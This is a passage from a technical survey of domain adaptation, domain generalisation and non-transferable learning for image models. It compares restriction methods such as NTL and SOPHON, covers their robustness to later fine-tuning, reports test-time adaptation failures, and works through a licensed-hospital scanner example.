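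Nguyen and colleagues argue that some useful features are shared by only some of the domains, so matching every pair of domains discards them. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2021) makes a related argument about features found in a single domain. In photographs, a fish often appears in the ocean and a dog in a house, but a sketch may have no background. A representation that is invariant across photographs and sketches has to discard the background, which carries some information about the label. Bui and colleagues prove that when a source domain has such information, a representation that keeps it holds more information about that domain's labels. The theorem does not cover the target domain, where the background may no longer match the animal.

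Their method therefore trains two feature extractors. Domain-adversarial training makes the first extractor's features invariant across domains, while a domain-classifier loss trains the second to produce features that identify the domain. A penalty keeps the two sets of features uncorrelated, and the final classifier uses both. The method also treats each source domain in turn as a practice target, to favour domain-specific features that help on new domains. Zeng and Lu use the same kind of domain-classifier loss, with the same sign, to restrict transfer. The sign of a domain term is therefore not enough to tell whether the training is meant to help or prevent transfer.

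Bui and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds. In each of three source domains, each digit class had its own background colour. In the target domain, each class had the background colour it had in one of the source domains.

| Features used | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Invariant only | 65.7 |
| Domain-specific only | 70.7 |
| Both, without practice targets | 80.4 |
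| Both, with practice targets for the domain-specific features | 89.7 |

This dataset was built to make domain-specific features useful in the target, so it demonstrates that they can help but not how often they do. The benefit was much smaller on the seven DomainBed collections, where the method averaged 67.9%, compared with 66.6% for ERM and 67.5% for CORAL.

Son and colleagues obtained a larger gain with CLIP. Their method, CLIP-DCA, adds a second output to the image encoder and trains it to recognise visual styles, using 4,096 synthetic images in 512 styles. A further loss makes the class output uncorrelated with the style output. The encoder keeps information about the domain, but the final prediction is meant not to depend on it. They started from the version of CLIP that had partly forgotten DomainNet and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Average accuracy on the 33 other datasets was 45.5%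 without fine-tuning, 43.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 42.5% with domain-adversarial training and 48.6% with CLIP-DCA.

Domain information alone was not enough. When the experiment also trained on the captioned images, teaching the image encoder about styles raised the average only from 49.0% to 49.1%. Separating the class output from the style output raised it to 50.8%, and also teaching the text encoder about styles raised it to 52.1%. These results support a weaker form of step 2, in which the representation may depend on the domain but the prediction should not.

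Others still favour removing domain information earlier. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, argue that the rich visual features of pretrained models carry misleading cues from the training environments. They instead guide training with language embeddings, which describe an object with less detail about its appearance, and report state-of-the-art results with several networks. The two approaches suit different shifts. Keeping the background helps when fish in the target domain are still in the ocean, but hurts when they are on a kitchen table. It is impossible to predict from the training data alone which kind of shift a new domain will bring.

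### What each aim has to guarantee

The aims also differ in how many models, domains or procedures they cover. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the available adaptation procedures and $\mathcal{A}_B$ the procedures a user can carry out within a budget $B$ of data and computing power. Let $\tau$ be the highest acceptable error and $\kappa$ the error that a restriction must exceed. With $\exists$ for "there is" and $\forall$ for "for every", the requirements are

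$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Adaptation:}\quad & \exists A\in\mathcal{A}:\ \varepsilon_T(A(h))\le\tau\\
\text{Generalisation:}\quad & \exists h\ \forall D\in\mathcal{G}:\ \varepsilon_D(h)\le\tau\\
\text{Restriction:}\quad & \exists h:\ \varepsilon_S(h)\le\tau\ \text{ and }\ \forall A\in\mathcal{A}_B:\ \varepsilon_T(A(h))>\kappa.
\end{aligned}$$

Adaptation succeeds if one procedure works on the known target. Generalisation, in its worst-case form, needs one model that works on every domain in the set $\mathcal{G}$ without later adjustment. Restriction needs every procedure within the budget to fail. If 99 out of 100 procedures leave the target error at 90% and the other reduces it to 5%, adaptation has succeeded and restriction has failed, regardless of the average error.

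If the thresholds and sets of procedures are the same for both aims, the target condition for restriction is met exactly when adaptation from that model fails. In this sense the two aims are more opposed than the sign-reversal argument suggests. But reversing the loss of one adaptation method does not ensure that adaptation fails, because the user can choose another method.

A model can fail at both generalisation and restriction, so restriction is not the negation of generalisation. A model fails to generalise if it does badly on even one domain in the set, whereas source-only restriction requires it to do badly on every domain except the source. Wang and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network fails at both, because its accuracy is too low on SVHN for generalisation and far too high on USPS for restriction.

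Progress in adaptation therefore weakens restriction. Each new method adds to the set of procedures, so the lowest error that any of them achieves can only fall or stay the same. In tests by Hong and colleagues, PLUE, a source-free method published in 2023, raised an NTL model's target accuracy from 9.9% to 52.8%, although Wang and colleagues had predicted in their original paper that source-free adaptation would be ineffective on such models. Progress in restriction does not generally weaken adaptation, because it affects only models that their developers choose to restrict. It could still harm a hospital that downloads a model and tries to adapt it without knowing it is restricted.

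A user also has to tell which procedure has worked. Scores that need no target labels are unreliable for this, but a few labels are enough to detect a large recovery. With 20 labelled images, a model with 10% accuracy gets about 2 right and a model with 50% accuracy gets about 10 right.

Some restriction methods take later training into account. Hong and colleagues describe ArchLock, which searches for a network architecture $a$ that stays poor on the target even with the best weights $\theta$:

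$$\max_a\ \min_\theta\ L_T(a,\theta).$$

The inner minimum has the right form because it represents the most successful attack. The search can only estimate it by training each candidate in particular ways, so a better training method could reach a lower loss. Domain-adversarial adaptation also has two opposing sides, but the developer controls both and can discard the domain classifier at the end. In restriction, the opponent arrives after training and chooses the method.

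Restriction therefore needs a lower limit on the error that any user could reach. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues prove a roughly similar guarantee for protected data, a lower limit on how far the outputs of unauthorised models deviate. This is not a lower limit on error, because a changed output can still be correct.

### Low accuracy, hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

If a two-class model has 0% target accuracy, reversing its answers raises that to 100%. In the one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues, one labelled target input would be enough to show that the source classifier needs reversing.

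Low accuracy on the target domain is therefore not the same as lack of knowledge. If the two classes are equally common, answers that are always wrong carry one bit of information about the label, the same as answers that are always right. Random guesses are correct half the time and carry none. Yet if both models had perfect source accuracy, the overall score in NTLBench would be 100 for a model that is always wrong on the target domain and 75 for one that guesses there.

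With ten equally common classes, models with 0% accuracy can differ widely in how much label information their answers contain. If a model always adds one to the correct class number, its answers contain the full 3.32 bits. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each answer rules out only one class and carries about 0.15 bits.

The choice of training target affects whether a user can recover the correct answers from the model's output. Hong and colleagues describe two options in SOPHON. One inverts the correct labels, and the other trains the model to give every class the same probability. In a two-class problem, a user could repair a model trained on inverted labels by reversing its answers. Equal probabilities remove the information about the correct class from the output, but earlier layers may still contain it.

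Knowledge is hidden if a user can recover good target performance with far less data or computing power than training a new model would take. It is absent, for practical purposes, if starting from the restricted model gives the user no advantage over starting from scratch with the same data and computing power. A restriction is fully effective only if the knowledge is absent, which cannot be established by measuring target accuracy before any attack.

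Galstyan and colleagues offer a way to locate part of the hidden knowledge. They freeze the representation, use target labels to find the lowest target error that any classifier on top of it can achieve, and compare this with the model's actual target error. For the reversed two-class model, the actual error is 100% and the lowest achievable error is 0%, so the entire failure lies in the classifier. If both errors were high, it would mean that the representation does not separate the target classes in a form the classifier can use.

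Hong and colleagues' attacks test restricted models in a similar way. Retraining only the last layer on labelled target data restored almost no accuracy, but retraining the whole network raised three of the five models above 50%. The first result rules out a simple fault in the last layer. The second could mean that the earlier layers retained useful features or that the network learned the task again from the new data. Training a fresh network on the same data would help show which explanation is right.

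A restriction that can be lifted with a small key hides the model's knowledge rather than removing it. Zeng and Lu's small adapter, for example, restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. A developer who wants authorised users to regain access this way must therefore rely on other users not finding a substitute for the key.

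## Robustness to ordinary changes in the data

A licensed customer's data can change even if they never try to remove the model's restriction. For example, a camera may lose focus, a microphone may pick up wind, or a hospital may buy a new scanner. Adaptation, generalisation and restriction have different side effects when the data changes.

### Adapting to new data at the expense of old data

In the earlier blood-test example, where patients are ill above 50 at the first hospital and above 60 at the second, a cut-off of 48 gave errors of 2% and 12%. Moving the cut-off to 60 removes every error at the second hospital but raises the error at the first to 10%. More generally, since $\lambda$ is the smallest achievable sum of the two errors, every classifier satisfies

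$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \ge \lambda.$$

A perfect fit to the target therefore leaves a source error of at least $\lambda$, which is 10% here.

Methods that train on both labelled source data and target data limit this loss of accuracy on the source domain, because their objective still includes the source error. The objectives used in source-free and test-time adaptation don't include it. A user can keep a copy of the original model, but then has to know which version to use for each input.

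Test-time adaptation can also fail on the new data it adapts to. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as noise, blur and fog. The images arrive in three difficult streams: one at a time, in class order, or with all 15 corruptions mixed together. The baseline is Tent, a standard method that updates the model after each batch to make its predictions more confident.

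Tent failed almost completely on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, which relies on averages over the current batch. Accuracy fell from 18.0% without adaptation to 2.1% on the class-ordered stream and 0.1% on single images. Mixed streams cause trouble because the same average is applied to images from several conditions. If a feature averages 16 in foggy images and 4 in bright ones, an evenly mixed batch averages 10, and subtracting 10 centres neither group.

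Group and layer normalisation avoid this problem by computing averages within each image. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the most severe corruptions for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer with layer normalisation. Niu and colleagues propose SAR and SAR² as remedies.

| Network | Stream | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Single images | 30.6 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 53.8 |
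| ResNet-50 | Class order | 30.6 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixed corruptions | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| Transformer | Single images | 29.9 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
| Transformer | Class order | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Transformer | Mixed corruptions | 29.9 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 61.2 |

Tent made the ResNet worse on all three streams. It raised the transformer's average accuracy on two of them, but still failed almost completely in some cases. On single images with shot noise, for example, the transformer's accuracy fell from 6.7% to 1.0%.

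These failures occur because Tent's loss rewards confidence, like the first part of SHOT's loss, but lacks the second part, which rewards variety. A model that confidently puts every image in the same class therefore gets the best possible score. Niu and colleagues observed this collapse under severe noise but not under moderate noise. The gradients grew sharply before the collapse and then fell almost to zero, which suggests that a few unreliable images had caused it.

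SAR therefore skips images with uncertain predictions. For the rest, it minimises the highest entropy $E$ that any small change $\epsilon$ to the adjustable weights $\theta$ could produce:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} E(x;\theta+\epsilon).$$

SAR favours weights that a single bad update cannot disturb much, and it restores the original weights if the average entropy of its predictions becomes suspiciously low. SAR² adds a running average of the representations for each predicted class. It penalises redundant features, and it penalises the model for confidently assigning the midpoint of all the classes to one of them.

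Niu and colleagues also let the models adapt to one corruption after another without resetting them, again with images in class order. SAR's accuracy with the ResNet fell from 37.2% to 27.4%, below the 30.6% of the unadapted model, while SAR² fell only from 51.7% to 49.3%. Adapting to earlier corruptions had evidently made SAR less accurate on later ones. This is only indirect evidence of forgetting, because the test did not include the clean photographs on which the network was originally accurate.

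Resetting the model after every image prevents such damage, but then the model can't learn from earlier images. MEMO, which works this way, reached 39.1% with the transformer on single images, compared with 67.4% for SAR². With the ResNet, MEMO took over 15 hours to process 50,000 images, while SAR² took under four minutes.

### Corrupted and missing inputs

A fixed model avoids these instabilities, but a method that improves accuracy on unseen domains may not help with a blurred lens or a broken sensor. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, published in May 2026, introduced MMDG-Bench to test this on models that combine several kinds of input. The benchmark covers six datasets for recognising actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging sentiment. The study compared ERM with eight specialised methods, using 7,402 trained networks. It tested each method with its default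 settings and ten random alternatives, and used training-domain validation to choose among them.

The main robustness tests use HAC, a collection of videos with sound in which humans, animals and cartoon characters perform seven actions. Each model trains on two of these domains and is tested on the third. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for ERM and four of the specialised methods.

| Training | Clean | Wind noise in audio | Blurred video | No audio |
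|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 | 68.2 | 60.1 | 67.1 |
| SimMMDG | 70.8 | 70.9 | 58.0 | 70.5 |
| MOOSA | 71.0 | 69.4 | 62.2 | 69.6 |
| MBCD | 70.2 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 69.9 |
| CMRF | 69.4 | 65.1 | 59.4 | 66.2 |

MOOSA's two-point lead over ERM on clean data held when the video was blurred. SimMMDG had almost the same clean-data lead but fell two points behind ERM on blurred video. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between clean and blurred accuracy is only about 0.35. Part of this is noise, since accuracy varied by one or two points between repeated runs and the clean scores are close together. But the results give no reason to assume that a gain on unseen domains carries over to corrupted inputs.

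Removing the video lowered every method's accuracy by 36 to 44 points, and ERM's fell to 28.5%. Most of this loss probably occurred because the sound contains little information about the action, since a stronger audio network trained on sound alone also reached only 28.5%. Training ERM with one input randomly hidden raised its accuracy without video to 32.7% and didn't change its accuracy with both inputs, so the original model had made somewhat poor use of the sound.

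How much these changes reduce accuracy depends heavily on the task. In one test of motor-fault diagnosis, nine models trained at one rotation speed and tested at another were 45% to 63% accurate on clean data. Random noise reduced all nine to between 17% and 28%, while guessing among the six motor conditions would give about 17%. MBCD was the most accurate method on clean data and lost the most accuracy. In sentiment analysis, noise lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points. Removing the text raised or preserved every method's accuracy, probably because the models were trained on English text and tested on Chinese.

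More varied training data improved accuracy more than a better method, at least on clean inputs. On HAC, ERM's accuracy rose from 61.5% with one training domain to 68.9% with two, whereas replacing ERM with the best specialised method added only two points. On motor faults, training on three speeds instead of one added 27 points, while the best method added eight.

### Adversarially altered inputs

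MMDG-Bench does not test adversarial inputs. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) evaluates image augmentation on unseen domains, corruptions and adversarial attacks, but it uses PACS and Office-Home for the unseen domains and other datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for the corruptions and attacks. It can therefore show whether an augmentation helps with each problem separately, but not whether one trained model withstands all three.

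The evidence for adaptation is more direct. In *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) attacked adapted models with small changes to the target images. The table shows average accuracy (%) on Office31 for CDAN, an adversarial adaptation method, alone and with two defences.

| Training | Clean target images | Altered target images |
|---|---|---|
| CDAN | 88.2 | 34.7 |
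| CDAN with ordinary adversarial training | 69.9 | 59.1 |
| CDAN with DART | 88.0 | 87.4 |

Successful adaptation gave little protection against deliberate changes. Ordinary adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, helped but lowered accuracy on clean images by 18 points. Huang and colleagues attribute such losses to the lack of labels for the target data. If training only requires a network to give a clean image and its altered version the same prediction, it can meet that requirement while classifying both incorrectly.

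Their method, DART, separates the two tasks. It first adapts a model in the usual way and freezes it. It then trains a second model to match the frozen model's predictions on clean images, and to give those same predictions when the images are altered. Because the clean predictions have a fixed reference, they cannot drift towards the wrong answers.

DART's 87.4% is probably too high. On one of the six pairs of domains, its accuracy was 94.1% on clean images and 94.7% on altered ones. A worst-case attack could never raise accuracy, because it could always leave an image unchanged, so this attack must have missed some harmful changes. Huang and colleagues also used all the target images for both robustness training and testing. These problems do not weaken the result for undefended CDAN, since a stronger attack would only lower its 34.7%.

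### Restricted models on legitimate data

Target-specified restriction is aimed at one domain, but Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, found that it also harms performance on others. They tested restricted models on third-party domains, which have the same classes as the source and target but differ from both. In one experiment, MNIST was the source and MNIST-M the forbidden target. The table gives accuracy in per cent for an ordinary model and two restricted ones.

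| Test data | Ordinary | NTL | CUTI-Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with noise of 0.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| MNIST with noise of 0.5 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 9.1 |
| MNIST with noise of 1.0 | 72.1 | 29.9 | 9.1 |
| SVHN | 37.9 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| SYN-D | 35.3 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

The owner had not intended either restricted model to fail on noisy MNIST. Both still worked when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.5, NTL misclassified a third of the digits and CUTI-Domain did no better than guessing, while the ordinary model lost only a few points of accuracy.

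The restricted models also fail in a way that is dangerous for a legitimate user. With CIFAR10 as the source and STL10 as the target, they assigned all the target images to a single class. They also tended to choose that class for CIFAR10 images with noise of only 0.1. The restricted models became more confident as noise increased, whereas an ordinary model becomes less confident. A hospital that sends low-confidence predictions to a doctor would therefore miss many of these errors.

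Hong, Shen and Liu suggest that the behaviour learned for the target generalises better than that learned for the source. When they made small changes to the weights, the loss rose steeply on source images and much less on target images. Such sharpness often accompanies poor generalisation, though these measurements do not prove that sharpness is the cause.

Their remedy is to add a term to the restriction objective that keeps predictions stable on altered source images:

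$$L_{\text{robust}} = L_{\text{ntl}} + \lambda_{\text{df}}\,\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_S}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(p(x)),\,f(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a collection of alterations, such as added noise, speckle and motion blur. The maximum selects the alteration that changes the predictions most, and $\lambda_{\text{df}}$ sets the weight of the term. The term adds a generalisation objective to the restriction objective, since it trains the model to work on simulated domains close to the source.

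With CIFAR10 as the source, adding the term to CUTI-Domain changed accuracy from 84.3% to 83.6% on the source and from 9.9% to 10.0% on the target. On VisDA, source accuracy rose from 93.3% to 95.4% and target accuracy fell from 10.3% to 7.0%. The term therefore interfered little with the restriction. Its purpose was to defend against later retraining, and these results do not measure how much accuracy it restores on noisy or blurred images. It should restore some, because it trains the model to be accurate on such images, but probably only for changes similar to those in $\mathcal{P}$.

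Standard evaluations of restriction would not reveal the problem. The criteria in the survey by Hong and colleagues are accuracy on the source, failure on the target, and resistance to later attacks. High source accuracy in NTLBench therefore does not show that a model will still be accurate on the same customer's data a year later.

### A licensed hospital replaces its scanner

Suppose a developer licenses a diagnostic model to one hospital and applies source-only restriction, using scans from the hospital's current scanner. The hospital later buys a new scanner that produces slightly sharper images with different contrast. The patients, diseases and licence are unchanged, but the images no longer come from the source domain.

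The restriction may be designed to make the model fail on such images. The source-only version of H-NTL, for example, treats blurred and sharpened source images as forbidden data, whereas the stability term described above trains the model to keep working on some of the same alterations. Both treatments of a blurred scan are reasonable, and we cannot tell from the source data which one the licence requires.

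Suppose the new scanner could belong either to the licensed hospital or to a clinic with no licence. The developer has the same training data in both cases, so the same training procedure produces the same model. If that model works on scans from the new scanner, the result is wrong for the clinic, and if it fails, the result is wrong for the hospital.

Even data from the new scanner would not always solve the problem. Let $P_L$ be the distribution of scans and diagnoses at the licensed hospital after the change, and $P_U$ the distribution at an unlicensed clinic. For any model $h$,

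$$\big|\varepsilon_{P_L}(h)-\varepsilon_{P_U}(h)\big| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L,P_U),$$

where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the clinic has the same scanner and similar patients, this distance might be 0.1. A model with a 5% error at the hospital then has an error of at most 15% at the clinic. No training method can make it useful to one and useless to the other, because the licence is a fact about the user and leaves no trace in the scan.

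The developer therefore has to specify a boundary, such as a maximum distance between a scan and the source data. In an invented example, scans from the old scanner are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 10, those from the new scanner from 6 to 16, and those from unlicensed users with other equipment from 8 to 28. A false refusal is a licensed scan on which the model fails, and leakage is the share of unlicensed scans on which it works.

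| Distance limit | False refusals, new scanner | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% |
| 13 | 30% | 25% |
| 16 | 0% | 40% |

A developer who had seen only scans from the old scanner might set the limit at 10, the smallest value that admits all of them. After the change, the model would fail on 60% of the licensed hospital's patients. Between 8 and 16, raising the limit by one unit reduces false refusals by 10 percentage points and increases leakage by 5. If licensed and unlicensed scans are equally numerous, a wider limit is better whenever a false refusal is more than half as harmful as a leak. In medicine it probably is, since the restricted model still answers and may give a confident wrong diagnosis.

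If the unlicensed clinic has the same new scanner, its scans are also spread from 6 to 16. Leakage is then always 100% minus the false refusal rate, so moving the limit to reduce one raises the other by the same amount.

A separate detector that rejects unfamiliar scans would at least make the failure visible, but current models are poor at this. One test in MMDG-Bench used HAC videos as the familiar inputs and kitchen videos from a different collection as the foreign ones. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar videos, the nine methods also accepted 71% to 83% of the foreign ones on average. Results were worst when the familiar videos were cartoons and the models had trained only on humans and animals. In that case, all nine methods tended to rate the kitchen videos as more familiar than the cartoons. A detector with this fault would reject the hospital's own new scans more readily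 than scans from elsewhere.

Instead of relying on distance, the developer can list the permitted changes in the licence, such as named scanner models or a range of contrast settings. The developer must then include correctly labelled examples of those changes in the authorised training data and exclude them from the forbidden data. This protects the hospital against anticipated changes, but the model will also work for any unauthorised clinic with the same equipment. The hospital's software could add an authorisation pattern to separate the two users, but only while the clinic cannot copy it.

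For a change that nobody anticipated, the hospital could try to adapt the model itself using a few hundred scans from the new machine. An unlicensed clinic could do the same with its own scans, so a restriction strong enough to stop the clinic would also stop the hospital. The hospital would then depend on the developer for an updated model every time it changed its equipment.

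## Whether a restriction survives further training

A clinic without a licence may obtain a restricted model's weights and train the model further on its own scans. Whether the restriction survives depends largely on what data the clinic has, so Hong and colleagues test restricted models separately against users with source data, labelled target data and unlabelled target data. Every licensed customer has source data. If no doctor has read a clinic's scans yet, the clinic has only unlabelled target data.

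The survey by Hong and colleagues covers eleven papers that introduced restriction methods. Four tested whether the restriction survived further training on source data, three tested further training on labelled target data, and none tested both. At the time of the survey, nobody had studied further training on unlabelled target data.

### Five methods on CIFAR10 and STL10

Hong and colleagues ran all their retraining tests on CIFAR10 and STL10, two sets of object images that share nine of their ten classes. They gave each user 10% of the training images and up to 50 passes through them. Users with labels retrained either the last layer or the whole network, starting from the last layer's existing weights or from random ones. Users without labels tried six source-free adaptation methods, which refit a model using its own predictions.

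The table gives source accuracy followed by target accuracy, in per cent. Each cell shows the attempt that reached the highest target accuracy, because a restriction fails if any attempt succeeds. The source-data column covers ordinary retraining only. For comparison, an ordinary model with no further training scores 88.2 / 65.7.

| Restriction | Before | Source data | Labelled target data | Unlabelled target data |
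|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 / 9.9 | 84.2 / 10.0 | 23.9 / 37.8 | 71.5 / 52.8 |
| CUTI-Domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 85.3 / 10.9 | 13.3 / 15.9 | 76.1 / 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 87.8 / 16.2 | 84.7 / 53.3 | 85.0 / 42.1 |
| CUPI-Domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 85.3 / 11.4 | 51.9 / 58.4 | 82.4 / 43.6 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 82.2 / 38.1 | 68.0 / 72.9 | 64.8 / 56.7 |

Ordinary retraining on source data left every restriction except SOPHON's largely in place. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' watermark tests, retraining on 30% of the source data did not restore accuracy on marked images. However, a method built to undo restrictions raised all five models' target accuracy to between 44.3% and 63.7% using source data alone.

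Retraining only the last layer on labelled target data never raised target accuracy above 25%. Wang and colleagues had added the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) term to their objective to prevent this kind of retraining from restoring accuracy. But H-NTL, CUTI-Domain and CUPI-Domain resisted it equally well without such a term, so the distance between representations does not seem to explain the resistance here.

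Retraining the whole network was much more effective, and raised SOPHON to 72.9%. The ordinary model scored 65.7%, but it had no training on target images. An ordinary model retrained on the same images would be a fairer comparison, and would probably score higher.

The low figures for NTL and CUTI-Domain in the same column are weak evidence that those restrictions hold. In one attempt, CUTI-Domain's model ended with 10.1% accuracy on the source and 8.8% on the target, which is no better than guessing. Training on labelled images should do better than that even from random weights, so the attempt probably failed for some technical reason. Both models also recovered more accuracy without labels than with them. A user who has labels can ignore them, and so can reach a target accuracy of at least 52.8% with NTL's model and 63.8% with CUTI-Domain's. By this measure, none of the five restrictions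 kept target accuracy below 50%.

Other experiments gave similar results. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used NTL to restrict a larger network so that it would fail on CIFAR10, then retrained it on labelled CIFAR10 images. Its accuracy reached 84.4% to 86.7%, about the same as an unrestricted network. Retraining only the last layer still gave 56.2%, whereas last-layer retraining failed in the tests by Hong and colleagues. In *Non-transferable Pruning*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) retrained a CUTI-Domain model on a tenth of the USPS digits. Its accuracy ranged from 56% to 96%, depending only on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. A restriction can therefore look strong only because the test used unsuitable settings.

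### The 2022 prediction about source-free adaptation

In 2022, Wang and colleagues predicted that source-free adaptation would be ineffective on NTL models and suggested that NTL could be used to attack such adaptation. They reported no test of this, but the reasoning was plausible, because source-free adaptation depends on knowledge that the source and target share, and NTL trains a model to represent the two domains differently.

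The later results partly support Wang and colleagues. Four of the six adaptation methods left the NTL model's target accuracy below 20%, and two of those also reduced its source accuracy to about 9%. SHOT, one of the methods Wang and colleagues had named, raised target accuracy from 9.9% to 29.6% but lowered source accuracy by 21 points. PLUE raised target accuracy to 52.8%.

The prediction was therefore wrong as a claim about source-free adaptation in general. PLUE's result also implies that the NTL model had kept much of its knowledge of the classes while failing on the target, because unlabelled images cannot teach a network which objects belong to which class.

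SHOT may help undo a restriction because it penalises a model for putting every image in the same class. Hong, Shen and Liu had found that NTL and CUTI-Domain models fail on STL10 in this way. If so, a restriction that spread its wrong answers over all the classes might resist SHOT better. H-NTL and CUPI-Domain resisted most of the six methods, but not the same ones. SHOT raised H-NTL's accuracy to 41.9% and left CUPI-Domain's at 11.3%, while PLUE raised H-NTL's to 20.1% and CUPI-Domain's to 43.6%. A developer who tested either restriction against only one method could easily have concluded that it was secure.

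Recovery often lowered source accuracy. PLUE lowered the NTL model's source accuracy from 83.9% to 71.5%, and retraining on labelled target data lowered it to 23.9%. The loss would matter to a user who wanted one model for both domains, but it is little protection against someone who wants only the forbidden task or who keeps a copy of the original weights.

A more serious limitation is that the tests used only one pair of datasets, CIFAR10 and STL10, with images of 64 by 64 pixels and one network, VGG-13. The two datasets are unusually similar, which is why an ordinary model transfers well between them. DomainNet, where the ordinary model in the same benchmark reached only 9.9% on the target, would offer much less transferable knowledge to recover. The results show that these restrictions can fail, but not how often they would fail on other data.

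### Simulating the user's training in advance

The original NTL objective measures the model's error on the target as it stands, and does not consider what later training could do. SOPHON, the method that Deng and colleagues introduced, includes that training in the objective. Let $\phi$ be a way of fine-tuning a model, drawn from a collection $\Phi$, and let $\phi(f_\theta)$ be the model that results. With $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the source and target losses, SOPHON solves

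$$\min_\theta\ \ \mu\,L_S(f_\theta)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[L_T(\phi(f_\theta))\big],$$

where $\mu$ sets the importance of source accuracy. If the only $\phi$ in the collection leaves the model unchanged, this reduces to the basic objective of restriction, the source loss minus the target loss.

The second term has no simple formula, so the method estimates it by simulating the user's further training. The idea comes from meta-learning, which normally trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. Each of the 800 rounds runs as follows.

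1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on target data for 50 steps, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size.
2. After every step, measure the copy's loss on other target data, and add up the results.
3. Adjust the original model so that the copy would have learned less. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of each weight through all 50 steps, so the method uses a cheaper approximation.
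4. Train the original model on source data in the ordinary way, to preserve its accuracy there.

Deng and colleagues also had to replace the usual loss on the target, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$, so training to raise the loss pushes hardest when the model is already wrong. In their trials, this training often diverged. They instead minimise $-\log(1-p)$, whose slope has size $p$ and so shrinks as the model fails. At $p = 0.01$, the slope is 0.99 for the usual loss and 0.01 for the replacement.

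Their other option, giving every class equal probability, needs no labels, but it blocks every classification task on the same images. With photographs of faces, the first option could block only the prediction of race.

### SOPHON's results and later tests

In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised object classes, and made CIFAR10 the forbidden domain. The restriction lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%. They then retrained several networks for 20 passes over labelled CIFAR10 images. The table gives the resulting accuracy on CIFAR10, in per cent. The ranges cover retraining with and without a new last layer.

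| Starting point | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 62.7 |
| Ordinary network | 44.5 | 84.8–85.1 |
| NTL | 56.2 | 84.4–86.7 |
| SOPHON | 10.4 | 13.3–15.2 |

A user would have got far better results by training a new network from scratch than by training the SOPHON network further. Deng and colleagues got similar results with four other forbidden collections and four other network designs, where accuracy after 20 passes never exceeded 20%. The method also worked on an image generator. After 20 passes on photographs of celebrities, the restricted generator's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from random weights.

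However, these results depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. The main experiment used momentum, which applies one learning rate to all the weights. Deng and colleagues also tried three common optimisers that adjust the learning rate for each weight, and extended those runs by 30 passes because accuracy was still rising.

| Optimiser | Random weights, 20 passes | SOPHON, 20 passes | SOPHON, 50 passes |
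|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 10.6 | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

With Adadelta and Adam, the restricted network eventually overtook the networks trained from random weights by more than 10 points. (Adagrad's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points.) Deng and colleagues point out that this took about ten times as much training, and that an ordinary network would still have been a better starting point. But the networks trained from random weights had almost stopped improving by then, so training them for longer would not have closed the gap, which means SOPHON had delayed the use of the restricted network's knowledge without removing it.

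The length of the simulation helps explain the delay. SOPHON simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning, while 20 passes through the data in the main experiment took 5,000 steps. The simulation used Adam, one of the optimisers that later overcame the restriction, so the optimiser was not the only mismatch. The conference reviewers raised a related concern that the paper covered only some of the ways a user might train the model.

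SOPHON did even worse in the tests by Hong and colleagues, where retraining on labelled target data raised its target accuracy to 72.9%. This was partly because the restriction was poor from the start, with accuracy of 69.5% on the source and 24.8% on the target. Ordinary retraining on source data raised source accuracy by about 13 points, which suggests that the model had not finished training. Hong and colleagues allowed every method up to 50 passes of initial training, and they note that SOPHON needs an extremely large number.

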